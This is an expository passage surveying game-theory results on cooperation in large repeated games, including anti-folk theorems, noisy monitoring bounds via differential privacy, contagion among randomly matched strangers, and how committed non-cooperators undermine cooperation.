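In *Some Remarks on the Folk Theorem in Game Theory*, Mamoru Kaneko (1981) called the multiplicity of equilibria pathological and removed it by assuming a continuum of players and limiting what they can observe. But Kaneko also thought that applying Nash equilibrium to repeated games involved a deeper conceptual difficulty, which limited observation does not resolve.

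Dubey and Kaneko (1983), in *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, proved the result in a general form and called it the "Anti-folk Theorem". Their key condition is that no player has *informational influence*, which means that no player can alter what the others observe by changing only their own plan. The others therefore act the same way whatever one player does, so any equilibrium outcome would still be an equilibrium outcome if the players observed nothing. Players who observe nothing choose a list of actions in advance, one for each round. Each player can change any entry without affecting the other rounds, so the lists are in equilibrium exactly when every round is a one-shot equilibrium.

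In a continuum of players, the condition holds even if everyone sees the whole past distribution of actions, as long as nobody can see what a single player did. It can also hold in a finite group. In Dubey and Kaneko's example, 500 players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and another 500 then see only which interval of length ten contains the total. If the total is 145, no single player can push it out of the interval from 140 to 150, so nobody in the second group can react to a change by one player in the first.

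This depends on where the total is. At 149.5, a player who had chosen 0.4 could change the result by choosing 1. A group can exploit such thresholds. Suppose a thousand players in the contribution game see the fraction of contributors rounded to the nearest tenth. They cannot sustain universal contribution, because one withdrawal leaves 0.999, which still rounds to 1. But suppose exactly 950 of them contribute, which rounds up to 1, and everyone stops for good if the report ever shows 0.9. Then a withdrawal by any of the 950 triggers the collapse. Each gets 0.45 per round by contributing and 0.949 once by withdrawing, so the plan is an equilibrium for any δ of at least about 0.53.

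Coarse observation alone therefore does not eliminate the difference between large groups and the continuum. A sequel to Dubey and Kaneko's paper, also titled *Information patterns and Nash equilibria in extensive games* (1985), developed a finite version of the results.

The continuum result also depends on how players weigh the future. Players who care only about their long-run average payoff lose nothing by contributing in the first million rounds, so equilibrium does not restrict play over any finite number of rounds. Massó and Rosenthal (1989), in *More on the "anti-folk" theorem*, noted that Kaneko's description of the equilibria differs under this criterion. They added some topological assumptions and obtained a version parallel to the one for discounting.

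### Noise that lasts as the group grows

Before writing the price-war model with Porter, Edward Green studied large finite markets in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (Green 1982, first published in 1980). Cournot had argued that markets with many firms are competitive. This seems to conflict with George Stigler's account of a cartel whose members watch the market for signs of cheating and react to them, which in principle any number of firms could do. Green showed that a single firm in a large market is not visible enough to sustain Stigler's equilibrium unless the firms have extraordinarily precise information.

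Green defined "large" in two ways. One adds copies of the original market, so that the ratio of firms to consumers stays the same while both numbers grow. The other treats agents' characteristics and actions as random draws from a population. Green's result covers only trigger strategies, in which a bad enough signal sets off a fixed response.

*Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes* (Sabourian, 1990) removed that restriction. In Sabourian's model, players see a random outcome whose probabilities depend only on how many players take each action. Under some further assumptions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game consists of approximate one-shot equilibria.

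Levine and Pesendorfer (1995) showed in *When Are Agents Negligible?* that, in a simple strategic setting, equilibria with finitely many players differ radically from those with a continuum, but that the difference disappears if the players' actions are observed with noise and the total noise does not vanish too quickly as the group grows. They linked this paradox to several debates in economics, including one on corporate takeovers. One of finitely many shareholders may hold the shares that decide a bid, while a shareholder in a continuum knows that theirs cannot.

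The contribution game illustrates what "too quickly" means. The table compares three reports of how many people contributed. Suppose everyone contributes and then one player withdraws. For each report, the table gives the largest change this can make to the probability of any event that depends on the report.

| Players | Fraction reported with a standard error of 0.05 | Each name misread a tenth of the time, only the total reported | Total reported with a standard error of half a contributor |
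|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 0.00008 | 0.0034 | 0.68 |

If the error in the reported fraction of contributors stays fixed as the number of players N grows, one player's influence on the report falls in proportion to 1/N. If the errors come from misread names, they partly cancel in a large group, and influence falls only as 1/√N. In both cases, a single player's action eventually becomes too hard to detect. If the error is half a contributor at any group size, a single player's action stays detectable, because the error in the fraction shrinks as fast as each player's share. A million players with such a report could still threaten one another almost as well as ten could.

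Large groups face obstacles other than noise. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) showed that when firms choose quantities, the folk theorem still holds as the number of firms grows only if demand grows at the same rate and the one-shot price stays clearly below the highest marginal cost.

### How many players can matter at once

The models of Green and Sabourian are *anonymous*, meaning that only the number of people taking each action matters. Real groups often aren't anonymous. A tax office has a file on each taxpayer, and some members of a committee are more important than others.

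In *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games* (1998, journal version 2001), Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky extended Sabourian's result to games in which the common outcome may depend on who did what. They also found a simpler reason for it. A player gives up an immediate gain only if doing so changes what happens later, and only a limited number of players can be *pivotal* in this way at the same time.

Their companion paper, *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, calculates that number. Suppose each player sends a random signal, and the signals together determine some outcome. A player's influence is the amount by which their signal can change the outcome's probability. Average influence is greatest when every signal has the same distribution and the majority decides. A player then changes the outcome only if the others are tied. If every signal is a fair coin toss, the chance of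 a tie is about 0.8/√N for N players, which is 0.08 for a hundred players and 0.008 for ten thousand.

Limiting the vote to a small committee gives its members more influence but leaves everyone else with none. At most, just over 60 players can each change the probability by 0.1, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

A similar limit applies to the contribution game. Suppose each name on the list is misread a tenth of the time, and the list decides only whether the project continues or ends for good. At δ = 0.9, a player in a large group will contribute only if this raises the project's chance of survival by at least about 1/18. With this error rate, the squares of the players' effects on that chance add up to less than 1.8, so fewer than 600 players can have an effect that large, even in a group of a million.

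Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, studied one large player, such as a government, that faces many small players and sees a separate noisy signal of each one's action. They found that as the number of small players grows, the equilibria still converge to those of the model with a continuum of small players, provided that the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded.

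That proviso matters because an employer who can only keep a factory open or close it has to treat all the workers alike, so a single worker's record hardly affects the decision. An employer who can pay each worker a separate bonus has an additional action for every worker. Each worker's record can then determine that worker's bonus, and its effect on the worker does not fade as the workforce grows.

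### A bound for every group size

The results so far describe what happens in the limit, whereas Pai and colleagues proved a bound for a given group with given signals. They measured noise using *differential privacy*, which the computer scientists Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith had introduced in 2006 to limit what a published statistic can reveal about any one person in a database.

Take any combination of actions and let one player switch to another action. Let P(E) be the probability that the signal falls in some set E before the switch, and Q(E) the probability afterwards. The signals are (ε,γ)-differentially private if, for every such switch and every set E,

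e^(−ε) Q(E) − γ ≤ P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + γ.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.001, an event that had a probability of 0.2 before the switch has one between about 0.197 and 0.203 afterwards. The theorem assumes that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It states that in any perfect public equilibrium, after every history, the players play an η-approximate one-shot equilibrium, with

η = δ/(1−δ) × (ε + γ).

The proof concerns one player in one round. Let u be the player's expected payoff in this round from the prescribed action, and u′ the payoff from some alternative. Let V(s) be the player's expected payoff from the next round onward if signal s appears. Signal s has probability P(s) under the prescribed action and Q(s) under the alternative.

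In equilibrium, switching for one round and then returning to the plan must not pay:

(1−δ)u + δ Σ P(s)V(s) ≥ (1−δ)u′ + δ Σ Q(s)V(s).

The function V is the same on both sides because the other players see only the signal and respond to it in the same way whatever caused it. Rearranging gives

u′ − u ≤ δ/(1−δ) × Σ (P(s) − Q(s)) V(s).

The left side is the player's temptation in this round, and the right side is the most that the others' reactions can offset. Let E be the set of signals that the prescribed action makes more likely. Since V(s) lies between 0 and 1, the sum on the right is largest when V is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most P(E) − Q(E).

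By the definition of differential privacy, Q(E) is at least e^(−ε) P(E) − γ. Therefore

P(E) − Q(E) ≤ (1 − e^(−ε)) P(E) + γ ≤ ε + γ,

because 1 − e^(−ε) is never more than ε and P(E) is never more than 1. The temptation is thus at most δ/(1−δ) × (ε + γ). This holds for every player and every alternative action, which is the definition of an η-approximate equilibrium.

The proof uses only the fact that one action hardly changes the signal, not the number of players, the form of the punishments or the details of the game. The factor δ/(1−δ) is the total weight of all future rounds relative to this one, which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99.

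Pai and colleagues extended the theorem, with the same η, to players whose choices also depend on their own past actions. They also showed that it holds for public-strategy Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, but only after histories that can occur when everyone follows the equilibrium strategies.

These models assume that a player's payoff reveals no more than the public signal does. If members of a group could work out the exact fraction of contributors from their own earnings, the noise in the public report would not hide it. So the payoffs players receive have to depend on the noisy signal, and they match the stage-game payoffs only on average.

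### How fast the bound shrinks

Suppose the players in a large anonymous game see how many people took each action, with a normally distributed error that does not shrink as the group grows. One player can change each fraction by at most 1/n, where n is the number of players. By a standard result on differential privacy, η is then at most a constant times

δ/(1−δ) × √(log n)/n.

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses a quantity, and the price is a decreasing function of average output multiplied by a random demand shock. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithm of the price is a term that one firm can shift by only about 1/n, plus noise. Pai and colleagues assume a lognormal shock, which makes the noise normal, and conclude that collusion may be impossible among many firms. They give the rate for this example as √(log n / n), but their general bound gives the faster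 rate √(log n)/n.

A deviation is easier to detect when players see several signals at once. With k separate noisy signals, γ grows in proportion to k, but ε grows only roughly as √k. For this reason, Pai and colleagues preferred differential privacy to the simpler measure of Green and Sabourian, which corresponds to ε = 0. Processing a noisy signal afterwards, for example by rounding or averaging it, cannot increase any player's influence on it.

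With private signals, the conclusion is only that the players play an η-approximate *correlated* equilibrium, with the signals serving as the mediator. For example, the two drivers at the narrow bridge can use correlated private histories to take turns. Pai and colleagues leave open whether some system of private signals can support every sequence of correlated equilibria.

Their example with private signals comes from the theory of learning in games. After each round, every player gets a noisy estimate of what each of their own actions would have earned. If one player can change another's payoff by at most μ, then η shrinks as the group grows only if μ falls faster than 1/√n. This is stricter than the requirement for a public count because it applies to all the players' signals together, and n independent signals contain much more information about one person than a single signal does. In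 the contribution game, μ is 1/N, so η still shrinks, but only at a rate of about 1/√N.

### The contribution game with a noisy report

Suppose that after each round of the contribution game, everyone sees the fraction of players who contributed plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that this report determines their payoffs. If one player doesn't contribute, the distribution of the report shifts by 1/N. This changes the probability of any event by at most about 8/N, so we can take that bound as γ and set ε = 0.

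Payoffs in this game range from just above −0.5 for a lone contributor to just below 1 for a lone non-contributor, so the theorem's bound has to be multiplied by about 1.5. At δ = 0.9, the others' reactions can offset a temptation of at most

9 × 1.5 × 8/N = 108/N.

Each contributor gives up 0.5 − 1/N in every round. With more than 216 players, this exceeds the bound, so universal contribution is not an equilibrium. At δ = 0.99, the limit is about 2,370 players.

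The limits can be tightened, because no equilibrium gives a player less than the minmax payoff of 0 or more than 1. This reduces the factor of 1.5 to 1 and the limits to 144 and 1,580 players. Above these limits, nobody ever contributes in any perfect public equilibrium, even occasionally. The same inequality applies to a player who sometimes contributes at random, because that player must find contributing as good as holding back in that round. In this game, the theorem's approximate one-shot equilibria therefore reduce to the exact one.

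Cooperation is impossible in groups above these limits, and it may fail in much smaller ones. In the simplest plan, everyone contributes until the report falls below a threshold, and then nobody ever contributes again. The table shows the largest group in which this plan works for at least one threshold.

| δ | Limit from the theorem, payoffs between −0.5 and 1 | Limit using equilibrium payoffs between 0 and 1 | Largest group that the simplest plan can support |
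|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 216 | 144 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 2,370 | 1,580 | 50 |

The simplest plan does badly because noise eventually triggers the collapse. Patient players care more about the collapse, so raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 less than doubles the size of the largest group. Whether other plans can close the gap between 50 and 1,580 depends on how much the group loses when it has to punish everyone together. A later section covers Sugaya and Wolitzky's sharper 2026 bound, which compares the information available per player with 1−δ.

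The group size at which cooperation becomes impossible grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−δ), so for any given group, the theorem rules out nothing if δ is high enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, point out that the same limitation applies to the whole line of work from Green onward. These papers hold δ fixed and let N grow, and they do not show that cooperation stays impossible as players become more patient. Their results are therefore compatible with the folk theorems, and a forecaster needs to know whether a group's size or its patience is more extreme.

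### Lists of names and spot checks

The theorem rules out little when the signal records each player separately. On the previous section's list, where each name is wrong a tenth of the time, holding back raises the chance that a player's own name is missing by 0.8, whatever N is. At δ = 0.9 the bound therefore allows a temptation of more than 7, while the actual temptation is 0.5, and the fines from that section work in a group of any size.

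Spot checks are an intermediate case. Suppose the group accurately publishes the actions of a few members chosen at random each round. Pai and colleagues note that a sample of k players out of n is (0, k/n)-differentially private, since a player's action affects the signal only if the sample includes that player. If the group checks five members per round, then at δ = 0.9 the bound rules out any contributions in groups of more than 91. The threat to stop contributing forever after one failed check sustains contributions in groups of up to 47. Nobody fails a check while everyone contributes, so the group never carries out the threat.

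If the group instead checks a fixed share of its members each round, the share needed does not depend on the group's size. A member who holds back gains less than 0.5 now but, if caught, loses 0.5 in every later round, which is worth 4.5 at δ = 0.9. So checking one member in nine is enough, though the number of checks must grow with the group.

### The thermostat game under noise

The contribution game becomes predictable in large groups because the temptation to deviate stays near 0.5 while one player's influence on the signal vanishes. In the thermostat game, the temptation also vanishes, since it is at most 70/N degrees. A prisoner who deviates moves the thermometer by exactly as much as they gain.

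Suppose δ = 0.9 and the room's temperature is the average of the dials plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. The prisoners can see and feel only this noisy temperature. Everyone sets their dial to a target, which is normally 99 degrees. If the temperature in any round is more than 0.2127 degrees below the target, the next round's target is 100. Otherwise it is 99.

Even if everyone follows the rule, the error takes the temperature below the cutoff in about 20 per cent of rounds. The prisoners therefore spend about a fifth of their time at 100 degrees, and the room averages 99.2.

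If a prisoner cools the room by a small amount t, the probability of a hot next round rises by 1.11t. A hot round means a loss of 1 degree, one round later, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11t, or t, which cancels the gain from cooling. The cutoff of 0.2127 makes the gain and the expected loss equal.

Larger reductions leave the prisoner worse off. The normal curve gets steeper from the cutoff towards its centre, so the chance of a hot round grows faster than the cooling does. This effect weakens as the reduction approaches 0.7 degrees, because a hot round is then almost certain and cannot become much likelier. With 101 or more prisoners, no single prisoner can cool the room by that much.

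A prisoner doesn't gain by turning a dial above 99 either. Doing so heats the room now and makes a hot next round less likely, but by less than 1.11 for each degree, because the curve flattens as the dial goes up. No prisoner gains from a single departure in any round, so the rule is a perfect public equilibrium for every group of more than 100 prisoners, including a million.

The next table compares the two games at δ = 0.9. It shows the largest loss that future reactions could cause a player who holds back in the contribution game, and the expected loss under the rule above in the thermostat game.

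| Players | Gain from not contributing | Most that the others' reactions can cost | Gain from turning a dial from 100 to 30 | Cost under the cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.495 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.072 | 0.07 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.0072 | 0.007 | 0.0071 |

The theorem of Pai and colleagues still holds for the prisoners, but it rules out nothing. Their payoffs range over 70 degrees, and one dial changes the probability of any event by at most about 112/N, so η, the theorem's bound on the temptation to deviate, is 9 × 70 × 112/N, or about 70,000/N degrees. The actual temptation is at most 70/N degrees, about a thousandth of that. For a million prisoners, the bound is 0.07 degrees, while nobody at 99 degrees could gain even 0.0001 by deviating. A room at 99 degrees is therefore an approximate one-shot equilibrium, and the theorem cannot exclude it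 because it predicts only that play will be such an equilibrium.

The room can stay hot even with a worse thermometer. If the error is 10 degrees instead of 0.25, every quantity in the calculation can be multiplied by 40. The target becomes 60 degrees, with a cutoff 8.5 degrees below it, and the punishment is still a round at 100. This rule is an equilibrium for any group of three or more, and the room averages about 68 degrees. More noise lowers the temperature that this kind of punishment can sustain, but adding prisoners does not.

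Pai and colleagues conclude that in large noisy games the equilibria of the repeated game "collapse" to those of the stage game, which would eliminate bad outcomes as well as good ones. Their theorem supports this when a player who departs from a one-shot best reply gives up an amount that does not shrink as the group grows, as contributors do. In the thermostat game, a prisoner's sacrifice shrinks as fast as their visibility, and the bad outcomes remain equilibria at every group size above a hundred.

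## Strangers who meet in pairs, and players who never cooperate, 1992 to 2025

In the large groups of the previous section, noise hid what each member did. In the models that follow, a random draw sorts N players into pairs each round, and each pair plays the partnership once. Both get 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk, while a lone shirker gets 3 and the lone worker −1. Players see exactly what their partner does but not what happens in the other pairs, and in the basic model they don't learn who their partner is. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, gives online dating and the refereeing of journal articles as examples.

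Working lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. When the partner is unknown, the gain of 3 goes to a random member of the population, so working is much like contributing in the contribution game. A player whose partner shirks can't retaliate later, because they wouldn't recognise the shirker if they met again.

### How one defection spreads

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members are strangers who meet in pairs. In what game theorists call a *contagion strategy*, each player cooperates until a partner shirks, then shirks with everyone they meet. The victim's next partners have done nothing wrong, but they start shirking too, and eventually the person who shirked first meets only shirkers.

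Suppose there are four players and one shirks in the first round. That player gets 3, and the partner becomes a second shirker. In the next round there are three equally likely ways to pair the players. In one, the two shirkers meet each other and nothing changes. In the other two, each shirker meets a worker, and after that all four shirk. The first shirker therefore expects 3 in the first round, 2 in the second, 0.67 in the third and 0.22 in the fourth, compared with 2 in every round from working. Working is better if δ is at least about 0.54.

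Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, give a formula for populations of any size. When k of the N players shirk, each of them meets a worker with probability (N−k)/(N−1). From these probabilities they calculate the *contact rate*, the discounted share of rounds in which a deviator will meet a worker. Meeting a worker is worth 3 to a deviator and steady work is worth 2, so in the partnership a player gains nothing by deviating first if the contact rate is at most 2/3.

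A larger population gives a deviator more time to exploit people who have not yet heard of the deviation. Each affected player can affect only one more per round, so the number of shirkers can at most double each round. The table shows the δ needed if it doubled every round. Players can't sustain universal work at a lower δ, because news of a deviation can't spread any faster.

| Players | Rounds before a deviation could affect everyone | Lowest δ at which universal work is possible |
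|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.94 |

Contagion needs slightly more patience than this because shirkers sometimes meet one another. With a thousand players, the threshold is about 0.89. If everyone could see every meeting, 1/3 would be enough for any number of players.

### Why victims might not pass it on

The threat works only if the victims want to carry it out. In a population of a thousand, someone whose partner shirks in the first round knows that there are now two shirkers, themselves included. If the victim shirks in the second round, there will almost certainly be four shirkers after it, compared with three if the victim works once more.

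The number of shirkers roughly doubles each round, so starting from three instead of four delays the outbreak by about 0.4 of a round. The delay benefits the victim, who can get 3 from each worker they meet until none are left. At δ = 0.99, the delay is worth about 1.1 in total, but the victim gives up only 1 by working now. Patient victims would therefore rather slow the outbreak than spread it, so the threat is not credible.

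Kandori's solution was to consider games in which a player who works while their partner shirks loses a great deal, so victims of shirking are afraid to work in case their next partner also shirks. Camera and Gioffré calculated a loss that is large enough for any δ. In a hundred-player partnership, that loss is 196, but the actual loss is 1.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found a solution that works for any prisoner's dilemma. After each round, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, after which everyone works again. If an outbreak of shirking continues with probability q after each round, players weigh its effects as if their discount factor were δq. Ellison sets q so that someone who has seen no shirking is just willing to work. Someone who has seen shirking then prefers to shirk, because one more shirker makes less difference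 when others are already shirking. With a thousand players and δ = 0.99, an amnesty chance of about 10 per cent per round lowers δq to the required 0.89.

Players don't need the random draw if they treat the game as several separate games. They might play one in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, another in rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on, and ignore in each what happened in the others. With ten such games and δ = 0.99, the discount factor within each game is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

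The amnesties also make cooperation more robust to mistakes. A player who shirks by mistake starts an outbreak of shirking, but an amnesty soon ends it. When mistakes are rare enough, players work most of the time.

Contagion relies on punishment also being the better action in that round, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. But when buyers meet sellers who may be careful or careless, a buyer who has met one careless seller still does better to trust the next, who is probably careful. Pei describes a solution that Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz published in 2019, in which buyers ignore careless sellers during a long opening phase and start to punish only afterwards. By then, a buyer who has met a careless seller believes that many others have too, and expects to gain little by trusting.

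Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved a folk theorem for nearly all games of this kind. The only condition on the game is full dimensionality, which Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem also uses, and some pairs may meet more often than others. The players need no records, conversation or public random draws, but they must all be rational and patient enough for the number of players.

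### Players who always shirk

Ellison doubted the assumption that every player is rational, which he thought might be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible" in large populations. A single "crazy" player who always shirked would set off the contagion. Amnesties deal with occasional mistakes but not with such a player, who would start a new outbreak after each amnesty.

The same difficulty affects groups with perfect information. Suppose a thousand people play the contribution game, and an accurate list of contributors appears after every round. Each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of being *committed*, meaning they never contribute whatever happens. About ten names will be missing even if every rational player contributes, so the group has to tolerate some absences. Say the group keeps contributing after the first round if at most m names are missing, and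 otherwise stops for good.

The group can also threaten to stop if someone contributes at first and quits later, since a committed player would never have contributed. But a rational player who never contributes looks exactly like a committed one, and their absence changes the outcome only if exactly m of the others are committed. If fewer are, the player avoids the 0.5 cost in every round and the project continues.

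For very patient players, never contributing is unprofitable only if m is at most 5. At m = 6 it becomes profitable, because the chance that fewer than six others are committed (6.7 per cent) is greater than the chance that exactly six are (6.3 per cent). But at m = 5, the project ends after the first round 93 per cent of the time.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no plan can avoid the problem in a large group playing an anonymous game, in which payoffs depend only on how many players take each action. Let qₙ be the probability a rational player assigns to n of the others being committed. Let Rₙ and Bₙ be the average payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the rational and committed players when n players in the group are committed.

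A rational player who follows the equilibrium expects Σ qₙRₙ. If the player instead copies the committed players from the start, a group with n committed members behaves exactly like one with n+1, so the player expects Σ qₙBₙ₊₁. In equilibrium, copying can't pay:

Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙBₙ₊₁.

The right side averages the committed players' payoffs with their number shifted up by one. Let Δ be the most by which this shift can change the probability of any set of numbers. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the shift can lower the average by at most Δ, which gives their Lemma 1:

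Σ qₙRₙ ≥ Σ qₙBₙ − Δ.

Committed players therefore do at most Δ better than rational ones. If the number of committed players is very uncertain, Δ is small, because one more of them hardly changes the odds. Sugaya and Wolitzky call the distribution of this number *smooth* if Δ goes to 0 as the group grows. It is smooth if each player has the same independent chance of being committed, however small, and this chance stays fixed as N rises.

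It is not smooth if the expected number of committed players stays fixed. With one expected, Δ approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. This is the chance that none of the others is committed, in which case no name is missing if the player contributes. If the player holds back, at least one name is always missing. A contribution group can stop at the first absence and keep its project going about 37 per cent of the time. With a larger expected number m, Δ is about 1/√(2πm), which is 0.13 for ten committed players and 0.04 for a hundred. In the artificial case where everyone knows that the number of committed players is even, Δ is 1, because one rational player's withdrawal would make the number of absences odd.

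The lemma limits cooperation when committed players take an action that always earns more than the alternatives. In the contribution game, a player who holds back earns 0.5 more than a contributor in the same round, because both receive the same fraction. If rational players contributed often, committed players would do much better than rational ones, which the lemma rules out. Sugaya and Wolitzky's general bound then implies that rational players contribute in at most a discount-weighted share 4Δ of rounds.

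| Players, each with a 1 per cent chance of being committed | Δ | Largest share of rounds in which rational players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 1.6% |

These limits hold for every δ and whatever the players observe, even an accurate list of everyone who contributed. The theorems from Green to Pai and colleagues require noise and a fixed δ, so they don't apply to a sufficiently patient group. Patience doesn't help here because players can't be sure why someone didn't contribute. Without players committed to never contributing, a million people with an accurate list could all contribute at any δ of at least 0.5. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being committed in this way, rational players hardly ever contribute.

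The result also covers the partnership with anonymous partners, where shirking prevails as N grows. In a market where some firms always produce their one-shot quantity, perhaps because they are unaware of the cartel, the industry's total profit goes to zero as the number of firms rises.

The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostat game. A prisoner who always sets 30 shares a room with the others, so he does no better than they do. The graded punishment described earlier still keeps the room hot when twenty of a hundred prisoners always set 30. A few committed players can therefore ruin cooperation in a large group without removing its bad equilibria.

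In an early draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky noted that a community can protect itself by splitting into smaller groups, though this gives up some gains from trade. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being committed to never cooperating, about 90 per cent of groups of ten contain no such player.

### When players can tell one another apart

People in real communities often know who did what and can treat each other differently. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, found that this can restore cooperation, depending on whether the others can hold a defector's payoff below the population average.

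An action is *population dominant* if it always gives a player more than the population's average payoff, by an amount proportional to the share of players who do something else. If committed players take such an action and the distribution of their number is smooth, rational players almost always take it too, at any δ and with any monitoring. The proof again compares a committed player with a rational one who copies them.

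Suppose the members of the contribution game can reward contributors with money. This money comes from other members, so it can't raise the group's average payoff. Someone who neither contributes nor sends money still receives the full benefit of the project, which is more than the average payoff. The rewards therefore fail in a large group, even though everyone can see who deserves them.

A compulsory fine of 0.6 in every round for holding back makes rational players contribute, because the fine is more than the 0.5 they would save. The fine has to be compulsory because committed players would refuse to pay it. The fines in the section on noisy signals were voluntary, and players paid them because otherwise everyone would stop cooperating. With committed players in the group, someone always refuses, so that threat would end cooperation from the start. An outsider with enough money, whom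 everyone knows to be rational, can also get people to work by paying those who do.

In the partnership, rational players can cooperate without money if identities are known and everyone sees everything. They work with one another and shirk with known shirkers, who then get 0. Patient rational players can still do this if each act of work also gives everyone outside the pair a benefit of less than 1. If that benefit is more than 1, a shirker whom everyone shuns still does better than average, and rational players in a large population almost always shirk.

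### When players can talk

If players recognise their partners but see only their own meetings, each pair can base its cooperation on its own history. A player who shirks gains 1 but loses 2 at every later meeting with the same partner, and they meet once in N−1 rounds on average. Working is better if δ is at least (N−1)/(N+1). Committed players do no damage under this plan, because each partner stops working with them. But the plan requires a δ of 0.98 for a hundred players and 0.998 for a thousand, far more than the 0.82 and 0.88 in the first table.

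For less patient players to cooperate, third parties would have to punish shirkers as well. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, proved that such cooperation is impossible in large populations if players communicate only through their actions. They assumed that each player has a fixed, independent chance of being committed to shirking. If the population size N grows faster than 1/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor, average payoffs go to 0, the payoff when everyone shirks.

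The proof bounds how much players can learn. Contagion would punish everyone whenever there is a committed player, so punishments have to target individuals, which requires knowing whom to punish. Each round, a player sees two actions, their own and their partner's, and each action can carry one yes-or-no signal. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that, averaged over N players, the effect of a player's type on k such signals is at most about √(k/N), multiplied by a constant that depends on how common committed players are. Learning much about everyone therefore takes on the order of N rounds, and a punishment delayed that long deters only very patient players.

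In the partnership at δ = 0.99, if each player has a 1 per cent chance of being committed to never cooperating, the bound implies that rational players work in at most 42 per cent of rounds in a population of a million, and at most 4 per cent in a population of a hundred million. As with the earlier bounds, cooperation may fail in much smaller populations. A later section covers how much information per player cooperation requires more generally.

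Players can overcome this limit by talking to each other. Each player keeps a blacklist of people who have shirked against a rational partner, and partners share their lists before they act. They then shirk with anyone on their list and work with everyone else. A shirker's name reaches nearly everyone within a number of rounds proportional to log N, even if the shirker never passes it on. For large N, cooperation is then possible if 1−δ is small compared with 1/log N, while pairs that rely only on their own history together need it to be small compared with 1/N.

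A blacklist should not include players who shirk to punish a blacklisted partner, because then nobody would want to punish. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest listing only those who shirk while their partner works.

Even then, the plan is only an approximate equilibrium. After many bad reports, a player may come to believe that almost everyone else is committed. Cooperating with a rational partner then brings no future reward, because the two will rarely meet again and there is hardly anyone else to cooperate with. This is very unlikely, but the possibility alone can unravel the plan, since players have to consider what their partners believe about the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky construct an exact equilibrium in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are rational, but its strategies are much more complicated.

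The number of possible messages must also grow exponentially with N, enough for a message to include a yes-or-no entry for each person in a sizable share of the population. This fits the role of gossip in real communities, which often shun individuals and seldom punish everyone at once.

The theorem assumes that committed players are selfish but not malicious, so they say whatever gets others to cooperate with them. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that the result would be harder to prove for malicious players. Players can manipulate written records too. In the model in Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2025), anonymous players can add signals to their own records or remove them, and those who expect to stay in the community long enough almost never cooperate.

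## How group size, patience and information trade off, 2023 to 2026

The folk theorems let δ approach 1 for a fixed group, and the theorems from Green to Pai and colleagues let the group grow for a fixed δ. Neither limit describes the many real groups that are both large and patient.

Suppose each person in a town of a thousand meets one random neighbour a week and discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. They are patient from week to week, with a weekly discount rate, 1−δ, of about 0.001. But any two of them meet only once in 19 years on average, and by then discounting has removed more than 60 per cent of the meeting's value. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026) that (1−δ)N, where N is the number of people, measures how rarely a pair meets. It is about 1 in this town and 0.01 in a group of ten equally patient people. The paper lets N, δ and the signal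 vary together and works out how far an advantage in one can make up for a disadvantage in another.

### One yes-or-no report

Suppose that after each round of the contribution game the players learn only whether everyone contributed. This is one *bit* of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If even one player doesn't contribute, the answer is no, so the threat to stop contributing forever works for any δ of at least 0.5, whether the group has ten players or a million.

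Now suppose every player *trembles*, meaning that with probability 0.1, independently of the others, they do the opposite of what they intended. The report depends only on what players actually did. In a group of a hundred who all intend to contribute, everyone actually contributes in only about one round in 38,000, so the answer is almost always no, whatever any one player does.

Asking a better yes-or-no question helps a little. If the report shows whether at least 90 per cent contributed, one of a hundred players can change the chance of a yes by about 11 percentage points, but one of a hundred thousand can change it by only about a third of a percentage point. Pooling reports from many rounds does not solve the problem at a fixed δ, because distant rounds have little weight. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem implies that, at any fixed δ, the number of bits per round must grow in proportion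 to N.

### Measuring what a signal can carry

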